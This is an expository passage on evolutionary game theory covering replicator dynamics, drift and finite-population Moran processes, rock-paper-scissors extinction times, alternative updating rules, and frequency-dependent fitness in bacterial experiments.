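Papadimitriou and Piliouras argued in 2019 that failure to converge is a weakness of Nash equilibrium, rather than of the dynamics as game theorists have traditionally thought, and that the outcomes of the dynamics should be taken as the prediction for a game.

The impossibility theorem supports their view less than its summary suggests, because it depends on a ring of equilibria and a strict definition of convergence. The complexity results don't settle the question for small games either, because they concern how computing time grows as games get larger, and the equilibrium of a four-strategy game is easy to calculate.

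A four-strategy example that Sandholm discusses is better evidence. Here ε is a small positive number.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | ε |
| Strategy 2 | ε | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | ε | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 4 | 0 | −1 | ε | 0 |

If ε were zero, this would be a partnership game with the potential −x_1 x_3 − x_2 x_4. The potential is −1/8 at the even mixture, and its maximum is 0, on a loop of four edges where every state is an equilibrium. If a population starts with a potential above −1/8 and moves toward strategies with higher payoffs, its potential can only rise, so it ends up on the loop. When ε is slightly positive, the even mixture is the only equilibrium, but an attractor remains close to the loop. Sandholm shows that most populations approach this attractor under every continuous rule that rests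 only at Nash equilibria and otherwise favours strategies with higher payoffs on average. The replicator equation also rests at the corners, but almost no mixed population converges to the even mixture under it either, because the even mixture repels nearby states in two of three directions.

A rule could lead these populations to equilibrium only by making people switch, on balance, to strategies with lower payoffs, so it would be odd to call other rules defective for not doing this. The mistake is using Nash equilibrium as a forecast in this game. Consistent with the folk theorem, the equilibrium is still the only state where a fully mixed population could come to rest. Attractors are the natural replacement as a forecast, but sink equilibria don't always identify them, and knowing that a population is on a chaotic attractor doesn't tell us which strategy will be common next.

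## Drift: where selection is silent and where chance decides

In a chaotic game, selection still pushes the population in a definite direction at every moment. When every strategy present earns the same payoff, selection doesn't push the population at all. In any finite population, chance also changes the strategies' shares, whatever the payoffs are. Biologists and economists use "drift" for both cases, but equal payoffs are a property of the game and can occur in a population of any size, while the effect of chance shrinks as the population grows.

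### When only cooperators are left

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows what can happen when strategies earn equal payoffs. In the version from the first section, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 a round, mutual defection gives each 0, and a defector gains 15 against a cooperator, who loses 5. Here, pairs play ten rounds, and the population includes unconditional cooperators as well as defectors and Tit For Tat players.

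| Payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector | against Tit For Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 100 | −50 | 100 |
| Defector | 150 | 0 | 15 |
| Tit For Tat | 100 | −5 | 100 |

Once the defectors are gone, cooperators and Tit For Tat players cooperate in every round and all earn 100. Every mixture of the two is a rest point, so if something else shifts the mix, the replicator equation does not push it back.

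The mix still matters because it determines whether defectors can come back. If y is the share of Tit For Tat, a lone defector earns 150 − 135y, which exceeds 100 when y is below 10/27, or about 37%. Above that level the population is at a Nash equilibrium and defectors die out.

We can calculate exactly what happens after a few defectors enter at a lower level. Let p and q be the numbers of cooperators and defectors per Tit For Tat player. Along every path, (p + q − 17)p^(1/9) stays constant, which gives the following outcomes.

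| Tit For Tat share when a few defectors arrive | Peak share of defectors | Tit For Tat share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 46% |
| 20% | 30% | 69% |
| 10% | 79% | 99% |
| Below 5.6% | 100% | 0% |

Defectors spread by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, who become rarer as a result, while Tit For Tat players lose only 5 to each defector instead of 50. If enough Tit For Tat players are left, they then replace the defectors and the population returns to full cooperation with more Tit For Tat players than before, after which drift can begin again. If too few are left, defection is permanent. An observer would see long periods of full cooperation, in which the share of Tit For Tat players changes invisibly, interrupted by sudden outbreaks of defection.

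### Evolutionarily stable sets

No single state on this line can be an ESS, since a neighbouring mixture always does equally well. One can ask instead whether the line as a whole resists invasion. An evolutionarily stable set, a concept due to Bernhard Thomas, is a closed set of states in which every member z satisfies

z'Ax ≥ x'Ax for every x near z, with equality only if x is also in the set.

A state near a member of an evolutionarily stable set can tie with that member only if it also belongs to the set. An ESS is an evolutionarily stable set with one member. Balkenborg and Schlag (2001) show in *Evolutionarily stable sets* that the number of such sets is finite.

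The cooperative states in the table above don't form such a set. Each mixture of unconditional cooperators and Tit For Tat players ties with its neighbours, so a set containing one of them would have to contain them all, including the population of only unconditional cooperators, which defectors can invade. Grim players cooperate until their partner's first defection and then defect forever. If they replace the unconditional cooperators, they and the Tit For Tat players still earn 100 from each other, but a defector gets only 15 from either. The populations made up of these two strategies therefore form an evolutionarily stable set, and defectors can't invade wherever the population drifts within it.

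### Small forces on a neutral line

Binmore and Samuelson (1999) argue in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection* that when selection favors no strategy over another, forces too weak to matter elsewhere can determine where the population ends up. They call these forces drift. They point out that models of learning typically have connected sets of equilibria that differ only in what players would do in situations that don't arise. For example, cooperators and Tit For Tat players behave the same way until somebody defects. Small disturbances that a model leaves out can determine whether such a set is stable, so Binmore and Samuelson argue that the model should include them.

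Suppose that two such forces act on the population in the table. A few defectors keep arriving, and now and then a Tit For Tat player stops bothering to retaliate and becomes an unconditional cooperator. The arriving defectors soon die out, but while they are present they hurt cooperators more than retaliators, which pushes the mix toward Tit For Tat. The lapses push it the other way. Let r be the rate at which each Tit For Tat player lapses, divided by the rate at which defectors arrive as a share of the population. If both rates are very small, the pushes balance where the share of Tit For Tat is

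(10r + 9)/(27r + 9).

That is 53% if the two rates are equal, 85% if lapses are a tenth as frequent as arrivals, and 39% if they are ten times as frequent. Halving both rates slows the population down but doesn't change where it ends up, because that depends only on their ratio. These forces therefore matter even when they are small. Binmore and Samuelson's 1996 working paper gives a sufficient condition for drift to create strongly stable states near a set of equilibria.

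### Chance in a finite population

Chance is the only disturbance that every finite population faces. The standard model of it is the Moran process, which the geneticist Patrick Moran introduced for types with constant fitness. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes the version for games. The population has a fixed size N. In each step, an individual chosen with probability proportional to its fitness produces an identical offspring, which replaces an individual chosen at random. Fitness is 1 − β + β × payoff, where β is the strength of selection. When β is zero, the game has no effect on who reproduces.

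Without mutation, one type eventually takes over, or reaches fixation. Let φ_j be the probability that a mutant type with j members does so. In each step its number rises by one with probability T_j⁺, falls by one with probability T_j⁻, or stays the same. The chance of success before a step must equal the average chance after it, so

T_j⁺ (φ_{j+1} − φ_j) = T_j⁻ (φ_j − φ_{j−1}).

If the mutant is neutral, the number of mutants is as likely to rise as to fall, and each additional mutant adds the same amount to the chance of takeover. That chance is 0 with no mutants and 1 with N, so a single neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Symmetry gives the same answer, because the whole population will eventually descend from one of today's N individuals, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

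With selection, each increment in φ_j is γ_j times the one before, where γ_j = T_j⁻/T_j⁺ is the residents' fitness divided by the mutants'. Adding up the increments gives

φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}).

In a population of 100, a single neutral mutant takes over the population 1% of the time. A mutant that is always 1% fitter than the residents takes over 1.6% of the time, and one that is 1% less fit still does so 0.6% of the time. Under the replicator equation, the fitter type would always win. Even in a population of millions, a single mutant with a 1% advantage disappears about 99% of the time, because its line usually dies out while it still has only a few members.

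### The one-third rule

In a game, a mutant's advantage changes as it spreads. Let g(x) be the mutants' payoff minus the residents' when the mutants' share is x. If selection is weak, γ_j is approximately 1 − βg(j/N), and the denominator of φ_1 is approximately

N − β Σ (N − j) g(j/N),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to N − 1. The advantage at each stage counts N − j times because γ_j appears in that many of the products. Early stages therefore weigh more than late ones. The weights fall in a straight line from the start of the invasion to its end, and the average position under such weights is one third of the way along. Since g is linear in x, this gives, for large N,

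φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/2) g(1/3).

So selection favours a mutant's takeover, making it likelier than 1/N, if mutants earn more than residents when mutants make up a third of the population. In a game with two stable outcomes, this one-third rule means that the threshold between them must be at a mutant share below one third. Traulsen and Hauert explain the rule by noting that an invader meets its own type a third of the time on average during an invasion.

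In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with m rounds on average, Tit For Tat, for example, does better than defection only when its share exceeds 1/(2m − 2). When m is more than 2.5, this threshold is below one third, and weak selection makes a single Tit For Tat player's strategy more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone, although the replicator equation predicts that it dies out. In a population of 100 with m = 10 and β = 0.0001, the probability that it takes over is about 1.1%, compared with 1% without selection.

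Under this rule, selection may favour neither strategy. If the threshold lies between one third and two thirds, a single mutant of either strategy has less than the neutral chance of taking over. The rule requires β to be small compared with 1/N. When β is much larger than 1/N, Traulsen and Hauert recover the replicator equation's result, and a rare strategy that starts at a disadvantage has almost no chance of taking over.

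### How the replicator equation emerges

The replicator equation describes the limit in which the population size N grows while the strength of selection stays fixed. This limit is easy to calculate for an imitation rule in which, at each step, one individual compares payoffs with another chosen at random and adopts the other's strategy with probability ½ + β × (payoff gap)/2. Unlike the imitators in the first section, this individual sometimes copies someone who earns less.

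Call N steps a generation. Each switch changes the share x of strategy 1 by 1/N, and in one generation the change has

mean βx(1 − x)g(x) and variance x(1 − x)/N,

as long as x does not move far. The mean is the two-strategy replicator equation with time measured in units of 1/β generations. The standard deviation is of order one over the square root of N. At equal shares it is 5 percentage points in a population of 100 and half a point in a population of 10,000. (Physicists call the mean "drift" and the random part "diffusion", while biologists use "drift" for the random part, which, as Traulsen and Hauert remark, can cause confusion.)

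*Paper-Scissors-Stone Model for Interacting Population and its Limit Theorem* (Okabe, Mano and Itoh, 1993) studies a rock-paper-scissors model in which individuals collide at random and the winner turns the loser into a copy of itself. It proves that, as the population grows, the shares follow a differential equation ever more closely and the remaining fluctuations approach a Gaussian process. *Discrete Stochastic Processes, Replicator and Fokker-Planck Equations of Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Claussen, 2008) shows that the Moran process leads instead to the first section's equation for separate generations, which has the same paths but a different speed.

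The approximation holds only for a limited time. However large N is, a population without mutation will eventually consist of one type, even in the Hawk-Dove game. But when selection maintains both types, as it does in that game, the average time to fixation grows exponentially with N, so the loss of either type is practically impossible in a large population. Selection can also keep the number of each type close to equilibrium. In Claussen's example, two types each earn 1 against the other and 0 against themselves, payoff alone determines fitness, and rare mutations restore a lost type. The long-run distribution of each type's numbers is approximately that of the number of heads in N coin flips, so in a population of 100, each type usually has between 40 and 60 members.

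### Rock-paper-scissors with a finite number of players

In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, selection keeps the product of the three strategies' frequencies, P = x_1 x_2 x_3, constant, so only chance can move a population from one closed orbit around the even mix to another.

On average, these moves lower P. If rock and paper are equally likely to gain one individual from the other, the average of the two possible new values of x_1 x_2 is x_1 x_2 − 1/N². Such an exchange happens with probability x_1 x_2 in each step, so it lowers the expected value of P by P/N² per step. There are three pairs of strategies and N steps in a generation, so chance lowers expected P at the rate 3P/N per generation. After N generations, expected P has fallen to about a twentieth of its initial value, and many populations have lost a strategy.

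Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, treat the distance from the even mix as a random walk. The variance of each share initially grows by 2/(9N) per generation, so with 1,000 individuals a share is typically almost 5 percentage points away from one third after 10 generations. Since the walk must cover a fixed distance and its variance after t generations is proportional to t/N, the time to extinction is proportional to N. Their approximation gives a 4% chance that a strategy is gone after N/10 generations, 48% after N/2 and 83% after N. In simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals, the chance of extinction plotted against t/N falls on a single curve.

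The estimated mean time to the first extinction is 0.62N generations. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, measured 0.54N in simulations with each of three updating rules, under both weak and strong selection. The second extinction soon follows, because one of the two remaining strategies beats the other.

When a win is worth more than a loss costs, selection pulls the population inward and chance pushes it outward. Under the imitation rule above, the expected change in P per generation is

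P [β(w − l)(1 − 3s) − 3/N],

where s = x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3 + x_3 x_1, as before. Averaged over all population states, with equal weight on each, the inward term contributes β(w − l)/420 and the outward term 1/(20N). They are equal at the critical population size

N_c = 21/(β(w − l)),

which Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, derived. Below this size the average tendency is toward the edge, even though the even mix attracts every infinite population. For a linear approximation to the Moran process, in which selection acts half as strongly for the same β, they obtain

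N_c = 2 + 42/(β(w − l)).

With w = 1, l = 0.8 and β = 0.45, the critical size is about 233 under imitation and 469 under the Moran approximation.

The balance between selection and chance differs from state to state, so the critical size does not sharply separate survival from extinction. Close to the even mix, 1 − 3s is almost zero, so chance outweighs selection in a population of any size. At the critical size, selection outweighs chance where 1 − 3s exceeds 1/7. A population of 233 with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% therefore tends to move inward, while one with 50%, 25% and 25% tends to move outward. As N grows, the region where chance outweighs selection shrinks toward the even mix, and the population stays near it.

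The three regimes differ most clearly in their extinction times. According to *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010), the time in generations grows exponentially with N when the even mix is stable, as a power of N when it is neutral, and as the logarithm of N when it is unstable. Schütt and Claussen get the same results in simulations for the first two cases, but for the unstable case they suggest a formula in which the time is still proportional to N in large populations, though shorter than in the neutral case. The logarithm is more plausible because an initial deviation of order 1/√N grows exponentially under selection, so multiplying the population by ten adds only a fixed amount to the time the deviation takes to become large.

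### Dormancy as a refuge

Many organisms have a reserve against the accidental loss of a type, in the form of seeds, spores or dormant cells. Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics*, add such a reserve to rock-paper-scissors. In their model, an individual usually inherits its type from the previous generation but sometimes from a much earlier one. If y_i is the share of type i in the dormant pool, the equations for a large population with w = l = 1 are

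dx_i/dt = x_i (Ax)_i + λ(y_i − x_i)

dy_i/dt = μ(x_i − y_i),

where λ and μ set the rates of exchange. When both are positive, the closed rings disappear and the even mix becomes asymptotically stable. The dormant pool is a record of past populations, in which recent ones count most. Because it lags behind the active population, it contains more of the types that were common earlier and have since declined, and their return dampens the swings.

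In the linearized equations without dormancy, a small disturbance circles the even mix every 10.9 units of time and never shrinks. With λ = μ = 1, each turn takes twice as long and shrinks the disturbance to about 40% of its previous size. If the two rates are equal, the disturbance dies out fastest when both are about 0.29. Very rapid exchange is less effective because the dormant pool then resembles the active population too closely to correct it.

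Chacón and colleagues also simulated finite populations. Without a seed bank, one type took over after about 150 generations in a medium-sized population and in fewer than 50 in a small one. In the corresponding runs with a seed bank, no type had taken over after 250 generations. Across 1,000 simulations per setting, stronger seed banks led to much longer fixation times. A seed bank also makes the population effectively larger, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a large population without a seed bank keeps circling, while a population with a strong one settles near the even mix. With nine types, each of which beats four others, some types vanished from the active population and reappeared several generations later, so a census of active individuals would have underestimated the diversity.

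This result comes from a model, and the paper reports no experiment. Dormancy may also give weaker protection in nature than in the model. In the model, the influence of past generations declines but never reaches zero, and in the limiting equations used for the simulations, chance acts only on the active population. Real seeds and spores die, and a small reserve can also lose a type by chance.

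## What changes under other updating rules

The replicator equation assumes continuous time, faithful copying, one population, and a switching rate proportional to the payoff gap. Changing one of these assumptions while keeping the payoffs fixed shows which results depend only on the game.

Many of the results for replicator dynamics also hold under other updating rules. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the folk theorem holds for every imitation rule under which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher per-capita growth rates. In rock-paper-scissors, if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing (w > l), the population also converges to the even mix when people switch to the best reply instead of imitating. If l > w, nearby populations move away from the even mix under both rules. The case w = l is the borderline between these two, so the outcome can depend on the rule.

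### Separate generations

With separate generations, the shares change according to

x_i(t+1) = x_i ((Ax)_i + c)/(x'Ax + c),

where the shares on the right are those at time t. The constant c is a background payoff that everyone receives whatever happens in the game, and it must be large enough to keep every numerator positive.

In rock-paper-scissors with w = l, the mean payoff is zero, so each generation multiplies a strategy's share by 1 + (Ax)_i/c. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the three multipliers average one. Their product is less than one unless all of them equal one, just as 1.1 × 0.9 is only 0.99. Away from equilibrium, the product x_1 x_2 x_3 therefore falls in every generation, and the closed rings of the continuous equation become outward spirals. In all zero-sum games, an equilibrium with every strategy present likewise repels the population.

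For w = l = 1, each turn of the spiral near the even mix takes about 10.9c generations and multiplies the distance from the mix by about exp(1.8/c). The distance grows by about 20% per turn when c = 10 and 2% when c = 100, so the population spirals outward slowly when c is large and the game has little influence on reproduction.

When it has a lot, separate generations can also overturn a result that isn't borderline. The even mix attracts nearby populations only if

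(c + w)(c − l) > c²,

meaning that a win and a loss together must leave a strategy ahead. With w = 2 and l = 1, c has to exceed 2. At c = 1.5 the even mix is still an ESS, but the population spirals away from it.

### Chaos with two strategies

A population with two strategies can't cycle under the continuous equation, but with separate generations its state can jump over the equilibrium. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, found that it can even be chaotic under another common map, which adds the replicator equation's rate of change to the current share:

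x_i(t+1) = x_i + x_i ((Ax)_i − x'Ax).

*Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games* (Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) gives an example in which strategy 1 gets 1 against itself and 5.34 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 gets 7.5 against strategy 1 and 0 against itself. Each strategy does better when rare, and the continuous equation leads to an ESS with 45.1% playing strategy 1. Under the additive map, a small deviation from the ESS becomes almost twice as large in the opposite direction in the next generation. If the share of strategy 1 starts at 46%, it goes to 43%, 48%, 39%, 57%, 23%, 69%, 8% and then 42%. The share never settles into a repeating pattern, and small differences between starting states grow by roughly half per generation on average.

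With the same payoffs and c = 0, the first map instead shrinks a small deviation from the equilibrium to 13% of its size in one generation, because it divides each change by the mean payoff, which is about 3.4 at the equilibrium. Pandit, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2018), in *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics*, prove that under this map, with two strategies and no negative payoffs, increasing a strategy's current share never reduces its share in the next generation. The population therefore can't overshoot the equilibrium, so cycles and chaos can't occur.

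Halving all the payoffs also restores convergence under the additive map. Chaos therefore requires payoffs large enough to change the population a great deal in one generation. Vilone and colleagues found only rest points in the range of payoffs that most studies use. The additive map can produce shares below zero or above one, and the other map fails if negative payoffs outweigh the background payoff. Pandit and colleagues conclude that neither is the better model in general.

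### Mutation

Suppose that each individual in rock-paper-scissors switches to each of the other two strategies at a small rate μ, whatever the payoffs. Strategy i then loses 2μx_i and gains μ(1 − x_i), which gives the replicator-mutator equation

dx_i/dt = x_i ((Ax)_i − x'Ax) + μ(1 − 3x_i).

Mutation adds one term to the earlier formula for the product of the shares:

d log(x_1 x_2 x_3)/dt = (w − l)(1 − 3s) + μ(1/x_1 + 1/x_2 + 1/x_3 − 9).

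When l exceeds w, selection pushes the population outward and mutation pushes it inward. The selection term can't exceed l − w in size, while the mutation term grows without limit as any share approaches zero, so mutation always wins near the edge. Close to the even mix, the two terms are proportional to 1.5(l − w) and 27μ, so selection wins there if

μ < (l − w)/18.

Below this threshold, the population moves away from both the even mix and the edge. The dynamics have no other rest point, so by the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem the population must approach a cycle. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) derives the threshold and shows that just below it the cycle is a stable limit cycle, which the replicator equation can't have with three strategies. For w = 1 and l = 1.225, the threshold is 0.0125. At μ = 0.01 the shares oscillate steadily with a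 period of about 10, and at μ = 0.02 the oscillations die out.

Mutation also stops each strategy's share from reaching ever lower lows. Selection can't shrink a share at a per-head rate greater than l, so mutation eventually keeps every share at about μ/(l + 3μ) or more. In the earlier example with w = 1 and l = 2, one strategy's share fell to 1 in a trillion. With μ = 0.001, the floor is about 1 in 2,000, and a strategy at that share needs only a few units of time to take over.

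It doesn't matter much which strategies mutate into which. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, studied patterns in which only some of the six possible mutations occur, all at rate μ. If k of them occur and the even mix remains a rest point, the threshold is (l − w)/(3k), so the rates at the threshold add up to (l − w)/3 whatever k is. A single type of mutation can produce a stable limit cycle. At higher rates, direction can matter, since fast mutation from paper to rock, against the direction of selection, can drive scissors extinct. Toupo and Strogatz expect stable cycles for every pattern but have not proved it.

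Changing the game can have a similar effect. Griffin and Wu (2023), in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*, keep the updating rule but add payoffs from encounters among three individuals. For some payoffs, rock-paper-scissors then has an unstable limit cycle. Populations inside the cycle converge to the even mix, and those outside spiral to the edge.

### Best response

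Under the best-response dynamics, a small fraction of the population revises at each moment, and everyone who revises switches to the strategy that does best against the current population. If b is that strategy, the state heads straight for the corner where everyone plays b:

dx/dt = b − x.

Best-response updating, unlike imitation, requires people to know the state of the population and work out the best reply. It also lets them adopt a strategy that nobody is using yet.

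The outcomes in all three versions of rock-paper-scissors can be explained by V, the payoff to the best reply b. Ties pay zero, so as the population moves toward b, the payoff to b shrinks toward zero and dV/dt = −V. The three payoffs add up to w − l, so V is at least (w − l)/3, with equality only at the even mix. If w exceeds l, V falls to this positive minimum in finite time and the population stops at the even mix. If w = l, the minimum is zero and the population approaches the even mix, whereas under the replicator equation it would circle forever. If l exceeds w, V is negative at the even mix, and the states where V is zero form a triangle around it, called the Shapley triangle. Every population that doesn't start exactly at the even mix approaches this triangle.

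At each corner of the triangle, two strategies tie for best reply and the population changes direction. For example, it stops moving toward all rock and starts moving toward all paper. Each side takes log(l/w) units of time, so every lap takes the same time, about 2.1 units when w = 1 and l = 2.

The replicator equation's time averages move around the same triangle because a strategy's share depends on its accumulated payoff, which is proportional to its payoff against the average population so far. During a long stay near a corner, the common strategy is therefore the best reply to that average, and the average moves straight toward the corner. An average over T units of time changes at a rate proportional to 1/T, so it follows the best-response dynamics with log T as the time variable. Stays that each last l/w times as long as the one before have equal lengths when measured in log T.

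### How dominated strategies survive

The replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated strategies because payoffs enter its growth rates linearly. Suppose instead that people meet others at random and copy someone who earns u at a rate f(u), which rises with u. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f((Ax)_i) − Σ x_j f((Ax)_j)).

A strategy that always earns less than one other strategy still dies out, since its value of f is always lower. But a strategy dominated only by a mixture can survive when f flattens out at high payoffs, because players then imitate a strategy with steady payoffs more than one with the same average payoff but large swings. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that whenever f isn't convex, there are games in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from a range of starting states.

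For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors with w = 2 and l = 1 has a fourth strategy, called Safe, that earns 0.1 against every strategy. The other three each earn 1 against Safe. An even mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns at least 1/3 against every opponent, so Safe is strictly dominated and dies out under the replicator equation.

Now let f(u) be log(u + 1.5) plus a constant. In a population of 90% rock and 10% Safe, both strategies earn 0.1. Rare paper players earn 1.9 and their share grows at a rate of 0.75, while rare scissors players earn −0.8 and their share shrinks at a rate of 0.83. Because the decline is faster than the growth, a population that starts near this state follows a heteroclinic cycle from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors. It stays near each of these states for a long time, with about 10% playing Safe. With linear f, the growth rate would be 1.8 and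 the rate of decline only 0.9, so the population would leave the cycle.

Separate generations have the same effect, because the logarithm of a strategy's growth factor is then log((Ax)_i + c), apart from a term common to all strategies. Another map multiplies each share by e^((Ax)_i) and then rescales the shares to sum to one. Under this map, the log-ratio of two strategies' shares changes by exactly the difference in their payoffs each generation, so dominated strategies die out again.

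A strategy that always earns less than another can survive if people don't choose at random whom to copy. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators. Suppose people prefer to copy rare behaviour, which adds three times the other strategy's share to each strategy's growth rate before the average is subtracted. Cooperation then settles at one third of the population. If people prefer common behaviour to the same degree, cooperation takes over whenever its share starts above two thirds.

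### Two separate populations

If the two players come from different populations, with states x and y and payoff matrices A and B, the equations are

dx_i/dt = x_i ((Ay)_i − x'Ay)

dy_j/dt = y_j ((B'x)_j − y'B'x),

where b_ij is the second player's payoff when the first uses i and the second uses j. A strategy's payoff no longer depends on how common it is in its own population, which removes the feedback that stabilises a mixture. Since the dynamics with separate populations preserve volume in suitable coordinates, as the section on attractors noted, no equilibrium with every strategy present can be asymptotically stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the full result: a rest point is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

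In the Hawk-Dove game with prize 2 and injury cost 4, let h and k be the shares of Hawks in the two populations. Then

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2k)

dk/dt = k(1 − k)(1 − 2h).

If both populations are slightly more than half Hawks, both return toward one half, as a single population would. But if one has slightly more Hawks than the other, its opponents do better as Doves, which increases the advantage of being a Hawk. Starting from 51% and 49% Hawks, the populations reach 99% and 1% after 11 units of time. The coexistence of Hawks and Doves thus depends on Hawks meeting other Hawks from their own population.

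When w exceeds l, the even mix in rock-paper-scissors loses its stability in the same way. Near this mix, the average of the two populations still spirals inward, but any difference between them spirals outward at the same rate.

### Scoring strategies by log-evidence

The strangest change in the literature keeps the replicator equation but replaces the payoffs in it. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, interpret the shares as one agent's degrees of belief while it plans its play against another. If the opponent plays action k with probability y_k, the score of strategy i is

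a_i1 log y_1 + … + a_im log y_m

instead of its expected payoff. They prove that a strategy that strictly dominates all the others then dies out from every starting state in which all strategies are present.

The result follows from treating payoffs as counts of predicted events. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so defection is treated as a prediction that the opponent will cooperate five times and defect once. Cooperation, with payoffs of 3 and 0, is treated as a prediction of three acts of cooperation and no defections. Each strategy's score is the logarithm of the probability of its predicted sequence. Each additional event makes a sequence less probable, so higher payoffs lead to lower scores. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, cooperation scores −2.1 and defection scores −4.2. Cooperation also scores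 higher against every other mixture.

The same rule leads to mutual defection in the Harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant strategy and best for both players, so it doesn't explain why selection for high payoffs might favour cooperation. A more conventional Bayesian reading keeps expected payoffs and treats a_ik as the logarithm of the probability of action k under hypothesis i, up to a constant for each column. This reading can't represent a dominant strategy, because the probabilities under each hypothesis add up to one, so no hypothesis can make every action more probable than another hypothesis does.

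Two-action games without dominant strategies keep the same kind of dynamics under log-evidence updating, but the equilibria move. In a stag hunt where a successful stag hunter gets 5 and a hare hunter always gets 3, the share of stag hunters at the mixed equilibrium falls from 60% to 43%.

The reversal can also depend on scoring events as an ordered sequence. If only the number of each action matters, the score gains a constant for the number of possible orders. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this constant favours defection by 1.79, and cooperation leads by at least 1.91 without it, so the reversal survives. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that adding 20 to every payoff, which doesn't change the players' incentives, raises the constant to 1.98, and defection then leads against some opponents.

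## Experiments with bacteria, lizards and people

Biologists have to measure the payoffs in a real population, and it isn't obvious that these depend on the mix of types. Microbiologists usually assume that in a well-stirred flask with one kind of food, a beneficial mutation has the same advantage whether it is rare or common. If so, the constant-fitness solution describes how the mutation takes over, and game theory is unnecessary.

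### Frequency dependence in a simple flask

Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in the preprint *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, using bacteria from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment. In that experiment, *E. coli* live on glucose, and researchers move one hundredth of each population to fresh medium every day. The team took five mutations that commonly arise and spread in the experiment's first few thousand generations and made 15 mutants by adding them to the ancestral strain one or two at a time.

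They then let pairs of strains compete for two days, with one strain starting at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99%, and counted the cells using fluorescent labels. They measured fitness as the change in log(x_1/x_2) per day, which under the replicator equation is the payoff gap added up over a day. If fitness were constant, this change would be the same at all four starting frequencies.

In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was. Most often the advantage shrank as the strain became more common, and only two pairs clearly showed the opposite. In at least two pairs, each strain had the advantage when rare, so the two could coexist, as Hawks and Doves do. Usually, however, the fitter strain stayed fitter at every frequency and only spread more slowly as it approached 100%. In simulations with the measured values, this slowing typically added hundreds of generations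 to a takeover.

The evidence covers five mutations in one medium. The team had reason to expect frequency dependence, because in earlier measurements one of the mutations had higher fitness when rare than when common. But the experiment's designers chose this medium to minimize ecological interactions, so frequency dependence is hard to find in it.

Ascensao and colleagues also report failures of transitivity, by which they mean failures of additivity. In several sets of three strains, one strain's advantage over another clearly differed from the gap between their advantages over the third, typically by around 20% in either direction. These failures don't amount to a loop, since the earlier example with margins of 2, 2 and 1 also violates additivity but has a clear ranking.

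### What running out of food can and cannot do

Much of the frequency dependence has a simple cause. Suppose two strains eat the same food and stop growing when it runs out after a time T. If their growth rates are r_1 and r_2, strain 1 gains

s = (r_1 − r_2) T

in log-ratio per day. When one strain is in the large majority, T is inversely proportional to that strain's growth rate, because a faster majority uses up the food sooner. A fast strain therefore has less time to benefit from its speed once it is common.

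Suppose strain 1 grows 10% faster and the population multiplies a hundredfold before the food is gone. When strain 1 is rare, it gains 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 per day. When it is common, the food runs out sooner and the gain is 0.46/1.1 = 0.42.

Since T is always positive, s always has the same sign as r_1 − r_2. Competition for food can therefore slow the winner's spread but can't reverse it, and Ascensao and colleagues conclude that the two pairs in which s changes sign must involve some other interaction. They also sampled the cultures about once an hour and found frequency-dependent differences well before the food ran low. In three of the single mutants, temporary advantages and disadvantages cancelled out over the day, so a daily measurement didn't detect them.

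A shared food supply can change which strain wins if the strains also differ in how soon they start growing. In *Tradeoffs between microbial growth phases lead to frequency-dependent and non-transitive selection*, Manhart, Adkar and Shakhnovich (2018) analyse a model in which each strain has a lag before growth begins, a growth rate, and a yield, the number of cells it makes from a unit of food. Two strains can coexist only if one grows faster and the other has both a shorter lag and a higher yield.

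Suppose a mutant grows 10% more slowly than the resident strain but starts growing 0.54 time units earlier, where one unit is the time the resident takes to grow by a factor of e. The mutant also makes twice as many cells from the same food, and the resident alone would multiply a hundredfold in this medium. When the mutant is rare, the resident soon exhausts the food, so the early start matters more and the mutant gains. When the mutant is common, the food lasts longer and the faster-growing resident has time to catch up. The two strains settle at about equal shares. Manhart and colleagues show that three strains with suitable traits can form a rock-paper-scissors loop, although they interact only through shared food.

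It is still unclear how often interactions outweigh differences in growth. *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness* separates the two effects in published data on mixed cultures of microbes and of cancer cells.

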